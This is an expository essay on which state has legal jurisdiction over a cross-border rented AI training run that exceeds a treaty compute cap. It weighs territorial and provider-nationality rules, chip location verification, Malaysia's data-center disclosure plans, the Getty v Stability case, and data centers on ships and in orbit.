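# Where a cross-border cloud training run legally takes place

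## The parties and places in a rented training run

A training run is the computation that turns a large body of data into a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. The biggest runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Clusters of that size are expensive to build, so many AI developers rent them from cloud companies and work on them over a network. The developer, the cloud company and the data centre can technically all be in different countries. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes training as far less tied to location than answering users' queries, where distance adds delay. A developer can therefore look abroad for cheap power, spare capacity or lenient laws.

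Governments and treaty drafters have begun to write rules for the largest training runs. Any such rule needs a way to determine which state is responsible for each run, which is difficult even in a single case.

A developer headquartered in state N rents a cluster in state H, the host state. The company that operates the cluster, the provider, is headquartered in state P. A firm in state Q designed the chips. When the run ends, the developer copies the weights to N and deletes what it left in H. A group of states has agreed to forbid training runs above 10^26 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip), but N has not joined. This run uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP. H, P and Q may or may not be members, and much depends on which are.

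### How big the run is

The limit of 10^26 FLOP is a compute threshold, which Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, define as a quantity of computation above which a violation becomes possible. By mid-2025, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), 10^26 FLOP had emerged as the standard level for extra scrutiny and was intended to rise over time. Part of the appeal is that only a few companies could make runs of that size, once or twice a year, so everyone else avoids the paperwork. Regulators worry about what a model can do, and computation serves as a proxy because larger runs have tended to produce more capable and so more hazardous models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, gives this reason for its caps.

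To see what 2 × 10^26 means in hardware, suppose the chips are H100s, a data-center model from Nvidia, and that each delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That is an assumption, about 40% of the chip's rated speed at 16-bit precision. Then 64,000 chips running for 90 days, at 86,400 seconds a day, give

64,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

With half as many chips, the run would take 180 days. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts of power with about 10,000 H100s, so this cluster would draw about 64 megawatts. They put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which the run would use roughly one in 300. They also say satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, so finding the building should be easier than identifying who is renting the machines, which satellite images don't show.

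At a steady pace, the developer passes 10^26 FLOP on day 45, although nothing in the building changes that day. Legislators could cap speed (FLOP per second) instead of total FLOP, an option that Koopmanschap and Barten also list. The choice matters for jurisdiction because a speed cap applies to a cluster, which has a physical location, while a cap on total FLOP applies to a run, which a customer carries out over three months on someone else's machines and which has no location of its own.

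### From contract to weights

Before the run starts, the developer signs a contract, quite possibly with a local subsidiary of the provider rather than the parent company in P, and uploads its training data to storage in H. Its engineers, who stay in N, open an encrypted connection, send a program and its settings, and start the job. Scheduling software in H then spreads the work across the 64,000 chips, which pass intermediate results to one another inside the building. The run needs few commands after that. The engineers monitor its progress from N and restart the job when hardware fails.

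The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained weights from which the run can resume. Checkpoints are stored on disks in H, and also in another country if the developer has arranged a back-up there. The finished weights take far less effort to move than to produce. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry to N in about half an hour.

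The provider has physical possession of the chips, since its technicians have the keys. It also runs the software that grants and withdraws access, and the staff who operate that software may be in H, P or elsewhere.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with providers and on their privacy policies to sort, by layer, the data that providers have about a customer's job. Every provider keeps billing records of the hardware a customer requested and the hours it used. Providers also log power consumption and traffic between machines, and some measure how hard each chip is working. Their systems are designed so that they usually cannot retain or inspect the customer's code, data and settings. The provider in this case therefore knows that it has rented out 64,000 chips for 90 days, but not what the model is for. It can see the chips running at a constant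 rate with little traffic to the outside world, the pattern that Heim and colleagues expect of frontier training.

Even billing records can show the most computation a customer could have used on any single run. At their rated 16-bit speed of about 10^15 operations a second, 64,000 H100s need 18 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so someone who rents them for two weeks cannot have exceeded that limit at that precision. To learn more, the provider has to infer what the customer ran. Heim and colleagues cite software that distinguished AI workloads with 95% accuracy, but they caution that researchers mostly generated the test data themselves, and that a 5% error rate may be too high when an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A customer can also disguise a job, which would probably slow it down, and can falsify much of the information providers use to identify it.

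### Bare machines, managed services and floor space

The developer in this case rents bare machines, which are whole servers, and installs its own software on them. Under a managed service, the provider also runs the scheduler, the storage and perhaps the training software, and the customer submits jobs. The provider then sees more of the run and does more of what an outsider would call conducting it. Heim and colleagues count both arrangements as compute provision if customers are free to decide what to run, but they exclude services that only offer access to ready-made models.

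Leasing floor space is a different business. The developer buys the chips, ships them to H and installs them in someone else's building, where the landlord supplies electricity, cooling and guards. Nobody rents out computing power here. A law addressed to "the provider" might therefore apply to no one, or it might catch a landlord who has never had a login. (The landlord is not quite blind, as it happens. Some of the research that Heim and colleagues cite sorted computing jobs by power draw alone.)

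Researchers also differ on who counts as an operator. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a review of 775 data-center projects outside the United States, counted a company as an operator if it either ran the data center or provided cloud services. Their default list of US operators includes both Equinix, best known for leasing space, and Amazon's cloud arm. This definition is reasonable for a survey, but a treaty would need a more exact one, because the company leasing out the space and the cloud company can come from different countries and have very different powers over the chips.

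### Making rules, hearing cases, using force

Lawyers divide a state's authority into three kinds. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) quotes the definitions from the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, a 2018 summary by the American Law Institute, a private body of US lawyers, judges and scholars. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply that law, mainly through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance. Each has its own limits, but people often confuse the three when they argue about who "controls" a foreign data center.

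Enforcement has the tightest limits. Dodge, Roberts and Stephan (2018), who drafted the Restatement's sections on jurisdiction, write in *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law* that it remains strictly territorial. P may forbid its company to rent to the developer, but P's police may not enter the building in H and shut down the machines unless H agrees. P can still threaten the company at home. That threat is more effective with a cloud than it would be with a steel mill, because the company can cut off a customer remotely from P. Heim and colleagues rate this step as highly feasible and say that providers already use it widely.

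Dodge and colleagues argue that customary international law (the law that arises from what states consistently do out of a sense of legal obligation) hardly limits adjudication, apart from immunities. US courts, for example, will hear a case against someone who was served with court papers while passing through the country. Other states dislike this, but they respond by refusing to enforce the judgments rather than by protesting that the practice is illegal. Ryngaert is less sure that custom sets no limit. This dispute is probably secondary for training runs, where the harder questions are whether a state may regulate the run at all and whether it can make anyone obey.

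### The Lotus and the accepted bases

The classic case on the authority to make rules began on 2 August 1926, when the French steamer *Lotus* hit the Turkish steamer *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Istanbul, Turkey prosecuted its officer of the watch, a Frenchman named Demons. France argued that Turkey could prosecute him only if a rule of international law allowed it, while Turkey argued that it could do so unless a rule forbade it. In 1927 the judges of the Permanent Court of International Justice split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

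Two parts of the judgment are relevant to cloud computing. First, the Court held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without a rule permitting it, but has wide discretion to apply its laws at home to events that happened elsewhere. Second, the negligence took place on the *Lotus* and the deaths on the *Boz-Kourt*, but the Court called these elements of the offence legally inseparable, so each state could deal with the whole incident. A remote training run is fairly similar, because an engineer enters a command in N and the computation happens in H.

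Lawyers no longer accept the wide discretion quite as the Court put it. Dodge and colleagues report that state practice has moved since, and that a state now needs a "genuine connection" with whatever it wants to regulate. Section 407 of the Restatement (Fourth) lays this down, and the sections after it list the usual connections:

- Territory. A state may regulate persons, property and conduct within its borders.
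- Effects. It may regulate conduct elsewhere that has, in the words of section 409 as reproduced in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, a "substantial effect within its territory".
- Nationality. It may regulate what its own people and companies do abroad and, more controversially, what others do to them there.
- Protection of the state. It may regulate certain foreign conduct that threatens its security, even with no other link.
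- Universality. Any state may punish a short list of offences, such as piracy and genocide. Training a large model is not on the list.

None of these headings specifies how much connection to a state is enough. Ryngaert writes in *International jurisdiction law* that territorial jurisdiction is uncontested in principle, but that it is unclear which territorial links suffice and whether a fleeting or accidental one does. His 2021 article gives the example of a dollar payment between foreigners that clears through a US bank account. Cloud computing creates many such links. The training data may cross a third country by cable, or a backup checkpoint may be stored on a disk there for a week. The older *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* referred to conduct that takes place "wholly or in substantial part" within a state. That wording would exclude the cable and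 perhaps the disk, but whether it covers the engineers' commands from N would be arguable.

### Several valid claims, one run

Applied to the case, the list produces a crowd.

| State | Link to the run | Usual basis | What it can reach at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | Building, chips, electricity | Territory | The cluster itself |
| P | Provider's headquarters | Nationality | The provider's managers and assets |
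| N | Developer's headquarters, engineers, finished weights | Nationality, territory | The developer, its staff, the weights |
| Q | Design of the chips | None that fits squarely | The chip designer and its future sales |
| A state where the model is sold or does harm | Customers or victims | Effects | Local sales and assets |
| A state whose security the model threatens | The threat | Protection | Often nothing |

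Richardson and colleagues likewise argue that several governments may assert overlapping claims over data centers in general, and that whether a claim turns into control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements. The claims also apply to different parties. H can give orders to anyone who uses the building. P, relying on nationality, can tell its own company not to rent out the machines, but the developer is not P's national. N can give orders to the developer but, in this case, has made no commitment to do so.

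Complete records of a training run can show where the chips were, where the engineers sat and where the weights went, but they can't settle where the run legally took place. Somebody has to decide which of those facts counts, and states can decide differently for different purposes. After the *Lotus* case, states changed which facts determine who may prosecute over a collision on the high seas. Article 97 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea now allows only the ship's flag state or the accused person's own state to do so. Under that rule, Turkey would have to release Demons on the facts of 1926.

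The drafters of an agreement that only some states join have to make this kind of choice. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, models an agreement in which China and the members of NATO cap training computation, while some states with lesser but real capability stay outside. Finke thinks it more likely that every state able to host frontier development would sign, and treats the partial agreement as the pessimistic scenario. That scenario is still plausible, because the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia would both be outside such a group, and in May 2025 the US president announced agreements to build frontier data centers in both, according to Brookings.

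Suppose that P, the cloud company's home state, is a member and H, where the data centers are, is not. If members have promised to police the data centers on their soil, no member has to act on the run. If they have promised to police their own cloud companies, P must stop it. If H is a member and P is not, H must stop the run under the first promise, and no member has to act under the second. A promise that covers only the members' own developers doesn't reach the run in either case, because the developer belongs to N, which is not a member. If every state had joined, the choice among these promises would determine only which government must act, and a poor choice would lead to some duplication. When some states stay out, the choice can also leave no government obliged to act.

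Article IV of the draft treaty binds each party, and "any entity within its jurisdiction", to the caps on training runs. How it applies in this case depends on that phrase, which might cover a company headquartered in the country, a building located there, or both. Treating P's company as the entity raises a further problem, because it rented out the machines and someone else did the training.

Few proposals cover rented compute. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of where chips are, but only two would make compute providers check who their customers are, and only one would restrict cloud access for states outside the agreement. The omission matters because renting is fast. Finke recommends that members be able to withdraw on four months' notice, reasoning from a scenario in which an outside state has acquired enough chips for a run at the limit and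 is starting to build a data center. Four months is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has yet built a frontier data center. The developer in N doesn't need to build one and can start as soon as it finds 64,000 chips to rent. If that takes less than four months, the run begins before a member that gave notice on the day the developer started looking is free of the limit.

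## Jurisdiction by the location of the data center

Under the simplest rule, a training run takes place where the chips that compute it are located. The run in the example therefore takes place in H, regardless of who owns the cloud company, where the engineers work, or where the weights go afterwards. A third country that only stores a backup checkpoint has no claim to jurisdiction under this rule, because no training happens there.

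The case for the rule rests on four premises:

1. Every run needs a cluster, and every cluster on land stands in some state.
2. A cluster big enough for a frontier run is too big to hide.
3. The host state can stop the run without help. It can send in inspectors, cut the power or seize the machines.
4. The host needs no other state's consent to act on its own territory.

If these premises hold, every run has a responsible state with the means to act, and the members of an agreement only have to enforce it within their own territory. But none of the premises gives H a reason to join.

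Most training runs today take place within one country, but that may change. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect developers to do large runs in a few big data centers as long as no agreement forbids them. A ban would push developers who wanted to evade it to spread a run over many smaller sites. If those sites were in different countries, the rule would place the run in more than one jurisdiction.

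### Finding a cluster and stopping it

Brookings describes data centers as costly to conceal, and their electricity use helps explain why. The 64-megawatt cluster in the example uses about 1.5 million kilowatt-hours a day. Training BLOOM, an older language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Ansari considers power monitoring good enough today for coarse detection, and adds that infrared imaging can detect the heat of an undeclared site. Power readings alone can't distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and according to Ansari no published study measures how often they would raise a false alarm.

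Scher and Thiergart are less sure that outsiders would find a secret data center. They would rather track the chips, which come through a narrow supply chain that governments can watch. Present experience is also a poor guide, because no ban has yet given cloud companies a reason to hide their data centers. Outsiders are most likely to find a data center when its clusters are rented out, since a provider that conceals it from governments will also struggle to find customers.

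Once the host knows about a cluster, stopping it is fairly easy. Brookings notes that disabling the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline, so officials in H don't need to understand the software. Host governments may also have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. Other states can also physically disrupt a cluster. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East and interrupted their power.

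The weak point of H's control over the data center is timing. If H cuts the power on day 60, the developer has already been over the limit for 15 days. H can stop the computation in its territory, but it can't take back the results, and a developer that keeps checkpoints abroad can continue training on other chips.

The host also has less independence in practice than in law. H can inspect a data center without anyone's permission, but it probably depends on foreign chips to equip one. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* reports that from 19 November 2026 exporters needed a US licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries, unless they were qualifying US firms. This dependence gives a host government reason to listen to Washington about what happens in its territory.

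### Malaysia's plan to count chips

A host country may know little about the clusters on its territory. Malaysia, for example, requires no licence to import AI chips and doesn't make data centers name their end users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to send US-made AI chips out of the country, but that rule doesn't cover their use in Malaysia.

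On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was planning a disclosure law. Companies that want to build data centers would have to report the operator, the location and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) they bring in, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), a bdnews24 report. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*, which draws on the national news agency Bernama, adds electricity use to the list and reports that 55 of 117 approved projects are operating.

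Johari later told the newspaper The Star that the duty will cover only GPUs subject to US export controls. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* reports his reply and adds that the digital ministry expects to put its data center bill to Parliament in 2027.

If H had such a law, it would know that someone had brought 64,000 H100s to one address. Officials could then identify the few sites able to reach 10^26 FLOP within weeks, but to learn whether anyone had done so, they would need customers' names and hours of use, which are in the provider's billing records. Johari said the ministry was gathering customer information and would continue to, but it did not yet have details of the operators' customers based in China. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times finds this unsurprising, since most operators had signed confidentiality agreements and those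 that only lease space may not know who uses the machines.

Electricity figures would provide a cross-check. A site that has imported 64,000 H100s but draws only 5 megawatts has probably moved most of them elsewhere or never switched them on. Johari said that some tenants had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. But the technology site Tom's Hardware, cited by The Vanguard USA, argues that nobody can work out the number of chips from power use alone. The minister had not said whether operators would have to report models and serial numbers, or whether inspectors would visit.

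The plan aims to keep chips from buyers that US rules exclude, not to limit training, and Malaysia has a lot to lose from being strict. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*. Yet the US blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and six related firms that November, and The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* reports that Malaysia's investment agency responded by saying it would advise data centers not to host or serve them. Earlier that month, Johari had said that if Megaspeed's Malaysian unit had bought GPUs for its own use in data centers, he couldn't see which law would let him investigate, though Malaysia had the authority to make such a law and hadn't used it.

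### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

Other states may not want to rely on the host's word about where chips are. Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to check. Inspectors can visit, count the chips and install cameras, which requires the host's permission but no new technology. Alternatively, a chip can show roughly where it is by answering messages from servers in known places.

In the second method, a server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a private key, a secret number stored inside the chip, and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. Over a radio link, at nearly 300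 kilometres a millisecond, the limit would be nearly 750 kilometres. Each server's limit defines a circle around it, and if several servers test the chip, it must be where their circles overlap.

A cheat can delay the signal to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near a given server, while a slow reply doesn't show whether it is somewhere else, because the chip may be abroad or may have a bad connection. If a chip doesn't reply at all, the test gives no information about its location, so the method needs a rule for chips that don't reply.

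Delay is also harder to interpret near borders. Many of Malaysia's data centers are in Johor, which faces Singapore across a strait about a kilometre wide. An extra kilometre of cable adds a hundredth of a millisecond to the round trip, which ordinary variation in network equipment can easily hide. Delay can therefore show that a chip is in that part of Asia, but not whether it is in Malaysia or Singapore.

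Scher and Thiergart consider theft of the key the main security problem. Someone who extracts it can put it in an ordinary computer next to the server and answer its queries promptly while the chip runs on another continent. They think the method probably needs better tamper protection than chips have had, and either new chips or a second processor beside each existing one. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require location checks on exported chips.

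### A claim that turned on the place of training

In January 2023 Getty Images, the picture agency, sued Stability AI, an English company, in the High Court in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. The judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (Smith, 2025), describes an arrangement much like the one in the example. Researchers from a group at a Munich university developed the first version over the internet, on a cluster outside the United Kingdom that Amazon Web Services, a US company, had made available to Stability.

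Getty alleged that Stability had copied millions of its photographs without permission to train the model. UK copyright covers only copying in the UK, so Getty had to show that some of it happened there. It had no direct evidence, so it inferred UK copying from facts such as Stability being registered and employing developers in the UK, according to *Stability AI defeats Getty Images copyright claims*, an account by Bird & Bird, the law firm that acted for Stability. The claim survived Stability's attempt in 2023 to end it before trial. Getty set out the details in a 28-page document only seven weeks before the trial began, and the judge, Joanna Smith, held that admitting all of it so late would seriously prejudice Stability.

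Stability said its software had downloaded each image to Amazon storage on the cluster and then made temporary copies in the chips' memory. Its witnesses testified that all training and development ran on cloud servers outside the UK, and that nobody had needed to download the training data to computers in Britain. Getty dropped the claim after the evidence closed in June 2025. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* calls Stability's evidence fairly convincing, but also blames the company's thin records and Getty's failure to follow up new leads properly.

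Smith therefore made no finding on where the training took place. The location of the computers decided the claim all the same, because Getty couldn't prove that any relevant copying had happened in Britain. An English court had an English developer in front of it and could have ordered it to pay damages, but the law it had to apply stopped at the border. Getty has also sued in the US, where Mondaq places most of the training. (The EU takes a different approach and attaches copyright duties to models sold on its market, wherever the training happened.)

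The parallel with a compute threshold is imperfect because Getty's claim depended on where the photographs were copied. If an employee had saved them to a laptop in London, Getty might have had a claim in the UK even though all the training happened abroad. Saving the photographs would not count toward a limit on computation.

Getty kept a second claim, under a provision designed to deal with foreign manufacture. Under section 27(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an article imported into the UK can be an infringing copy if making it there would have infringed copyright. Smith accepted that an article could be intangible, as weights are, but held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work, and that the weights of Stable Diffusion never had. Getty's counsel warned that companies could copy works abroad and import the resulting models into Britain.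 Smith replied that Parliament could not have meant the provision to cover a model that was not itself a copy. If she was wrong about that, downloading the weights in the UK would count as importing them, but using the model on a server abroad would not.

In December 2025 Smith let Getty appeal on all its grounds concerning the model. Her ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (Smith, 2025), also dismissed the training claim and required the order to record that Getty had abandoned it, so that nobody could later say the court had decided it. In November 2026 Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that Getty was about to put its case to the Court of Appeal, and on 23 November The Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still described the appeal as current. The appeal concerns the model, so it will not settle where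 the training took place.

### Choosing the host

Nothing in the judgment suggests that Stability used a foreign cluster to escape UK copyright law. But the main weakness of the territorial rule is that developers can train models on distant computers, so one that wanted to escape a limit could rent from a host outside the agreement.

Companies already go abroad for computing power when domestic or foreign rules restrict them. Chinese companies, which have been unable to import advanced chips directly since 2022, reportedly leased them in South-east Asia, where data centers could legally run them. The Straits Times cites an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, told The Business Times that large cloud companies facing restrictions on building in the US might build in Malaysia instead.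 Neither example involves a cap on training, but if companies will go abroad to get chips or building permits, they would presumably do so to avoid a ban.

The damage depends partly on how much capacity lies outside the agreement. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the US had about 75% of AI supercomputer performance and China 15% as of March 2025. These shares are based on the computing speed and physical location of clusters in a dataset published by Epoch AI, a research institute. The paper estimates that the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world total, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact shares.

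Other figures are easy to confuse because they measure different things. Richardson and colleagues counted projects regardless of size. Power figures vary with the stage of construction. Industry sources give 1.4 gigawatts for Malaysia, while The Business Times reports 12.3 gigawatts of planned projects with a secured electricity supply, and The Straits Times gives 23.5 gigawatts as the combined maximum demand of 117 data centers, more than half of which were not yet operating. None of these figures measures how many AI chips the country has.

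Suppose the US and China joined an agreement and every other state stayed out. By Pilz and colleagues' shares, about 10% of capacity would be outside the agreement. A tenth of the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide is about 2 million, enough for 31 clusters of 64,000. This figure is rough because it combines a 2025 share with a later chip count and treats every chip as equal to an H100. Many of the chips are also probably in small clusters or already in use, but the developer in N needs only one cluster.

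Which states join an agreement therefore matters more than how much of the world's capacity it covers. An agreement that covered 99% of the world's chips could still fail if the remaining 1% included a cluster for rent. Members could try to keep chips out of states that haven't joined, but they would then be regulating chips as well as data center locations. The rule also assigns a run to H even when a US company operates the data center, so members that rely on this rule alone give up any claim to jurisdiction through their own cloud companies.

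### A data center on a ship

A data center on a ship can leave the host state's territory. Under Article 92 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the state whose flag a ship flies has exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas, with a few exceptions. The territorial rule would naturally extend to treat the flag state as the host, but shipowners can choose their flag. Article 91 requires a "genuine link" between ship and state, yet it lets each state set its own conditions for registration, and some large registries readily accept foreign owners. A developer could therefore choose a flag state much as it chooses a host, except that the flag state would not need spare electricity or land.

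The projects announced so far are less exotic. In July 2025 the Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and Kinetics, part of the Turkish group behind the Karpowership floating power stations, announced a plan to turn a used ship into a data center of 20 to 73 megawatts and start operating it in 2027. At 73 megawatts, the ship could hold the whole cluster in the example. In October 2025 Samsung's shipbuilding arm agreed to work with OpenAI on floating data centers.

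A ship moored in a port is in the coastal state's territory, and that state can send inspectors aboard. The state's sovereignty extends 12 nautical miles from its coastal baseline, subject to other ships' right of innocent passage. From there to 200 nautical miles, Article 60 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives it exclusive jurisdiction over installations and structures used for economic purposes. A barge anchored there for years to run chips might well count as one, but a ship under way would not.

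The flag matters most on the open ocean, where other states would usually have no right to board the ship even if the flag state did nothing. The ship would have to generate its own 64 megawatts for three months, which would be expensive but plausible, since large cruise ships carry generators of about that size. Sending the two terabytes of weights home would take only about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit satellite link.

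Radio stations once used a similar tactic, broadcasting from ships outside territorial waters to avoid national licensing laws. Article 109 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets several states prosecute the people responsible, including the flag state, the state of their nationality and any state where people can receive the broadcast. The drafters didn't trust the flag state to handle the problem alone. A treaty on training runs could use the same list of states.

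### A data center in orbit

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids national appropriation of outer space, so no state has territory there, and the territorial rule needs a substitute there too. Under Article VIII, the state on whose registry a space object appears keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it while it is in space. A training run on a satellite would therefore count as taking place in the state of registry.

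Satellite owners have less choice of state than shipowners. Under the Registration Convention of 1975, only a launching state may register a satellite. A launching state is one that launches the satellite, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. If several states qualify, they decide among themselves which one registers it. A non-member could therefore become the state of registry by procuring a launch from a member's territory, but only if the member agreed. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty also requires states to authorise and continually supervise what their private companies do in space, a duty with no general equivalent for buildings on land.

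Computing in orbit is still on a very small scale. In November 2025 the US start-up Starcloud put a satellite with one H100 into orbit, and the company later said it had trained a small language model on the works of Shakespeare there. At the speed assumed earlier, one H100 would need almost 16,000 years for the run in the example. Companies plan to put much more hardware in orbit. Google announced in November 2025 that it would launch two prototype satellites carrying its own AI chips by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to operate up to a million satellites as orbital data centers.

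Jurisdiction over a cluster on a satellite would be clearer than over a ship, but enforcement would be harder than on land because inspectors can't visit the satellite and nobody can cut off the sunlight that powers it. The state of registry would have to order the operator to shut the chips down, or take control of the ground stations that send the commands, which may be in another state.

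## Jurisdiction by the nationality of the cloud provider

A second possible rule places a training run under the law of the state whose company operates the cluster, wherever the cluster is. In the example, that state is P. The rule relies on a state's ability to give orders to the company that operates a satellite or a foreign data center, even if the state can't send inspectors there. The run would stay under P's law if the provider moved the chips from H to a ship or into orbit, and H couldn't change that by staying out of an agreement.

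States already claim jurisdiction over stored data based on the provider's nationality. Richardson and colleagues note that the US and China both have laws compelling their companies to hand over data wherever they keep it (the American one is the CLOUD Act of 2018). To extend this approach to training runs, a state first has to know which companies are its own.

### Which state a company belongs to

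States use three main tests of a company's nationality: where it is incorporated, where it is managed, and who controls it. For the parent companies of the big American cloud providers, all three give the US. The tests often give different results for a subsidiary, which may be incorporated locally but have a foreign owner.

The leading judgment on corporate nationality is the International Court of Justice's *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970). Belgium sued Spain over its treatment of a holding company that supplied electricity in Catalonia. The company was incorporated in Toronto in 1911 and had its head office there, with some Canadian subsidiaries and some Spanish ones. A Spanish court declared the parent bankrupt in 1948, and Belgium claimed on behalf of Belgian citizens who, it said, owned most of the shares. The Court rejected the claim by 15 votes to 1. It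 held that the injured party was the company, and that the right to protect a company belongs to the state where it is incorporated and has its registered office, so only Canada could have sued.

The judgment is only partly useful here, because the Court was deciding which state may bring a claim for a company, not which states may regulate it. If the same test applies to regulation, P would have difficulty relying on nationality when the provider's parent company is in P but a subsidiary incorporated in H owns the chips and signed the contract with the developer. The subsidiary would be a national of H, whoever owns its shares. A branch, by contrast, has no separate legal existence, so an order to the parent also binds the branch.

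A Dutch court applied this reasoning to regulation in 1982. The US had forbidden foreign subsidiaries of American companies to sell oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, and Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American ultimate parent, cited the ban when it didn't deliver an order. The court in The Hague held that Sensor was Dutch, that the US therefore couldn't rely on nationality for jurisdiction over it, and that Sensor had to deliver.

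The Restatement (Third) leaves P a little more room to regulate. Under section 414, a state may not ordinarily regulate foreign companies just because its nationals own or control them. In exceptional cases it may, depending partly on whether the regulation is essential to a major national interest and whether the program can work only if it covers foreign subsidiaries. A cap on frontier training could plausibly meet both conditions. A conflict with the law or policy of the subsidiary's state weighs against regulation, and there would probably be one if H had deliberately stayed out of the agreement.

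Treaty drafters can settle some of this by choosing a test, as legislators already do. The US chip export rule of November 2026, for example, exempts some foreign companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in the US, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). A treaty could assign a provider to every member that meets any of the three tests. A company incorporated in Ireland, managed from London and owned by an American fund would then have three responsible states, which is untidy but leaves fewer gaps than a single test. Incorporation alone would be the easiest test to escape, because setting up a subsidiary takes only some paperwork. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, so if H stayed out, it could still claim the subsidiary as its own.

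### Who operates the world's data centers

The provider rule is of little use unless companies from member states operate much of the world's computing power. Richardson and colleagues tried to measure this outside the United States. They searched for projects in 193 countries and found 775 in 123 of them, with existing and planned investment of $360 billion. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each country, then checked the underlying sources by hand and used ordinary searches where it found nothing clear. The question's wording, "sovereign compute projects", may have favoured projects that governments advertise over ordinary commercial ones.

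The researchers checked each project that involved a company on their default list of operators, and didn't count the company if it had only lent money or supplied hardware. Chip counts hadn't been published for most projects, so they used investment value as a stand-in for computing capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
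| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Other domestic company | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | negligible | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

US companies operated fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these made up almost half the total value because they were much larger than average. The Chinese row includes projects that Chinese companies operate inside China. Richardson and colleagues think its figures are probably too low because public information on Chinese projects is scarce.

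By combining their 48% with an estimate from Synergy Research Group that 54% of world capacity is in the US, they calculate that the US could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's computing power:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76.

This figure combines the territorial rule and the provider rule, and only 22 of the 76 percentage points come from the nationality of operators abroad. The figure also depends on the assumption that a dollar of investment buys the same computing power everywhere, although land, labour and imported equipment cost more in some countries than in others.

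The largest gap in the data is that 36% of the value has no identified operator. Some of these projects were still being planned and may not have chosen one. If US companies ran all of them, the US share would be 84% rather than 48%. Of the value with a known operator, the US share is about 75%. The data is also dated, because collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the US president announced the agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

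Richardson and colleagues assigned each company the nationality of its headquarters and did not record which subsidiary owned the machines or signed the contracts. If a state may regulate only companies incorporated under its law, these percentages overstate its legal reach.

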